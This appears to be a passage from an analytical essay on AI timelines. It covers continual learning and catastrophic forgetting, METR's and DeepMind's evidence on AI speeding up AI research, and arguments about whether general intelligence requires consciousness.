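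By 2026 he and Javed had added an argument for why learning can never be finished, the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains all the other minds. An agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. Bigger training runs don't remove the problem, because none can cover every office, patient and workshop in advance.

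They reject simulated data for the same reason. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. A company could simulate the echoes, but only after hiring people who already understood them, and those people would have to correct the simulation whenever it was wrong. He would rather have the drone learn by flying around.

Patel accepted that models need to learn from experience, and asked why they couldn't start from a language model. A system that starts from scratch almost never succeeds at a hard task, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. One already trained on most of the internet gets some attempts right, and further training can build on those. The models that won gold medals in mathematics learned roughly this way.

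Karpathy had seen the alternative fail when he worked on Universe, an early OpenAI project whose agents used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agents pressed keys more or less at random, rarely earned a reward, and learned very little. Developers now train agents for the same kind of work on top of language models, and these agents are far more capable. This is good evidence for Patel's view, at least for tasks people do on computers.

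Sutton replied to Patel with an argument from history. He agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add learning later. In practice, he said, those who start with human knowledge become attached to it, and methods that depend on computation alone overtake them. He was thinking of chess and Go, among other cases, and the pattern is real. But it concerns which approach wins in the end. A language model that learned on the job could transform the economy even if a method that relied less on human knowledge overtook it ten years later.

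The two sides have also moved closer together than the argument about squirrels might suggest. In the 2026 interview, Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the "only point" of serious disagreement was that the model then stops learning. He wants to train a new model from scratch, but only because his method requires the model to learn how to learn while it learns everything else. If that worked, the result might well be a language model.

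### Methods for learning without forgetting

Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposed a cure with two parts. In the first, the network learns a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far a single example can move that weight. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights it should. The second part, continual backprop, addresses the loss of learning ability that Dohare's team measured. It works like ordinary backpropagation, except that it keeps adding new units with random weights to replace the random variety that a network starts with and loses during training.

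Sutton hopes to put the two together "in the next couple years", though he and Javed have a company to promote. So far, continual backprop has worked mainly on problems far smaller than training a leading language model.

Other researchers have had some success with existing language models. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta added a large bank of memory slots to a model. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on general-knowledge questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught it the same facts by adjusting all of its weights. The method resembles Sutton's step sizes in that both leave most of the network unchanged.

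In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published a method for training a model to do on its own what it can already do when shown an example. They show one copy of the model a worked example and train a second copy, which can't see the example, to respond as the first one does. The second copy learned new tasks better than a model trained directly on the examples, and forgot less. In one experiment, a single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

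These methods have taught models only a handful of skills, far fewer than a person learns over years of employment. They also need someone to decide what is worth learning, whereas a carer works that out for herself. Still, the results come from ordinary language models, so it is hard to argue that such models can't learn this way.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that it would take about a decade to make agents that people would treat like an employee or intern. He was objecting to predictions that 2025 would be "the year of agents". He used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but thought they couldn't do an employee's job because they weren't intelligent enough, were poor at using a computer and didn't remember what people told them.

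Patel asked why it should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had spent about fifteen years watching people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". An experienced researcher's intuition is worth something, but it isn't a calculation. His estimate also covered a whole list of faults, and he didn't say that continual learning alone would take that long.

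His account of the field gives some reason to expect surprises. He had seen two or three shifts change the direction of the whole field, and thought they came with "almost surprising regularity". He had also seen researchers try to build complete agents too early, and waste several years on video games before they had networks good enough to use as a foundation.

He was soon using agents far more himself. In January 2026, he wrote on X that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, with autocomplete, and that by December agents were writing about 80% of it. This doesn't contradict his forecast, since coding is only part of an employee's job and he was still checking the results. But one of the gaps he had in mind narrowed a great deal within three months, without any breakthrough in continual learning.

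Like Karpathy, Sutton doesn't use evolution to estimate how far away transformative AI is. He thinks mammals have exactly what machines lack, but he hopes to supply it within a few years. If he is right about what is missing, that supports the necessity condition. But the achievability condition is harder to defend when the best-known critic of language models is also among the most optimistic about supplying what they lack.

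### Does AI research need it?

Kokotajlo expected AI to automate most AI research even without learning on the job. AI research is the most important test of whether continual learning is necessary, because AI that could do the research without it might then develop it.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

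Their measure combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would have been:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

On this reading, AI assistance raised the pace from 1.18 to 1.9, a factor of about 1.6. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from every developer are included, and the same calculation then gives a factor of 1.3 for AI assistance. Other analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

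Even the middle of that range surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's account of the report, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

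The two findings concern different companies with different models, and each used its own index, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The term "end-to-end" also matters, because a laboratory can write code several times faster and still have to wait for experiments to finish. A month later, DeepMind's chief called AI's help a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International. Perhaps the help had grown by then. Progress may also get harder each year, and AI's help may have been keeping the pace steady. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which coding agents speed up research but perform unevenly.

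As far as outsiders know, the models in use at these companies don't change their weights as they work. If METR is roughly right, they can already speed up AI research a good deal without continual learning. But helping with research is different from doing it alone, as DeepMind's finding illustrates. The people who steer those code changes may be supplying what a model without lasting memory lacks, such as knowledge of what the team has tried and why it failed. They may equally be supplying judgment that a model would lack even if it remembered everything. Neither company's figures show which it is.

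A model's inability to keep learning also matters less in AI research than in most other work. Researchers record most of their work as code, logs and written results, which a model can read, and the company trains a new model every few months. The company as a whole therefore keeps learning even if no single model does. Care homes lack these advantages, as do law firms whose clients won't let anyone train models on their files.

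METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which would be surprising if the lack of continual learning were about to halt progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how carefully METR considered continual learning. The benchmarks would also show little of the harm that forgetting does over months, because they consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, which a model can often finish in a single session.

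Continual learning may well be necessary for AI to replace most workers, particularly in jobs that depend on knowing specific people or places. It looks much less necessary for AI to do most AI research.

### When consciousness evolved

Consciousness here means having experiences: there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. It leaves no fossils, so biologists who want to estimate when it evolved have to choose a traceable sign of it.

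In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use a kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, as a marker of consciousness. An animal capable of it can learn about a new combination of sights and smells, connect it with something that happens after a delay, and build on what it has learned to learn something else. They place its origin in the Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago, and find it in vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and octopuses. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt arrived at similar dates, 560 to 520 million years ago, by looking for brains that contain detailed maps of the senses. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that only mammals and birds are conscious, which would make consciousness much younger.

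Learning was chosen partly because of experiments on people. In one published by Robert Clark and Larry Squire in 1998, volunteers heard a tone and then felt a puff of air in the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection. When there was a gap of up to a second between the tone and the puff, only those who had noticed the connection learned to do this. Later researchers have disputed how general this result is, but it suggests that awareness helps people connect events across time.

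Blindsight supports the same conclusion. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet can guess what is there far better than chance. They rarely use this information unless asked to guess. In people, then, conscious perception seems to go with being able to use information freely for whatever they are doing.

Both findings are about how human brains do these things. Machines may do them differently, and some already do for the kinds of learning on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, builds new associations on old ones and handles delays. It can run in a few lines of code, and nobody thinks that code is conscious.

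### Does general intelligence require consciousness?

In *On the Link Between Conscious Function and General Intelligence in Humans and Machines* (2022), Arthur Juliani and colleagues looked for that link in three theories of what consciousness does. In global workspace theory, consciousness broadcasts selected information to the whole brain so that specialised parts can work on the same problem. In information generation theory, it produces an internal picture of situations that aren't present, and in attention schema theory, it gives the brain a simplified model of its own attention. All three connect consciousness with general abilities, and Juliani's team used the example of mental time travel, such as reliving last week's argument or imagining next week's interview.

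This is about as close as the scientific literature comes to saying that general intelligence needs consciousness, and it doesn't support the view that transformative AI is far away. The same paper found that many AI methods had already begun to include these functions, and it recommended mental time travel as a near-term goal. The paper is also about functions, and a program could broadcast information between its parts or model its own attention without anyone being able to tell whether it had experiences.

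The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that intelligence and consciousness don't have to occur together, even though they do in people. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. If he is right, computers might never be conscious, however capable they become. His view gives no reason to think that a lack of consciousness would hold AI back, although people sometimes take it as a reason to doubt AI's prospects.

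Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and James Shine (2023) list three things that brains have and language models lack. The first is the dense set of loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Neuroscientists have linked these loops to awareness in mammals. The second is the rich flow of sensation that comes from having a body. The third is what they call "skin in the game", meaning that an animal's continued existence depends on what it does. They thought engineers could supply the first two, but that the third might be harder in the near future. Their argument was about whether language models are conscious, so a forecast based on it would also have to explain what models can't do because they lack these things.

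In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose argued that intelligence requires understanding, that understanding requires awareness, and that awareness involves physical processes no computer can carry out. His main example was mathematics. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Penrose concluded from this that mathematicians see truths they couldn't reach by following rules. Most logicians reject this argument because it assumes that mathematicians' reasoning is consistent and that they can know it is.

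The proof of the Riemann hypothesis now makes Penrose's position harder to hold. He could attribute the insight to Alpöge, who guided Claude's approach, but by Alpöge's own account Claude was well ahead of him by the end. Penrose could also say that Claude was only searching, without understanding anything. But then a machine can settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics without understanding, and it is hard to say which transformative work does require it.

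Nobody seems to have made a full argument from consciousness to long timelines, and Penrose gave no date. Anyone making that argument would have to show that experience itself, and not just the brain functions that accompany it, gives people an ability that no unconscious process could provide. They would also have to identify work that requires this ability and that AI must do to be transformative. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which leaves consciousness out, doesn't make either task easier.

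A proponent of the argument would then have to show that engineers won't produce consciousness soon, even by accident. That seems hard to establish, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. The first step could also undermine the argument. If some ability required consciousness, a machine that displayed the ability would have to be conscious, and the argument would then give no reason to expect a delay.
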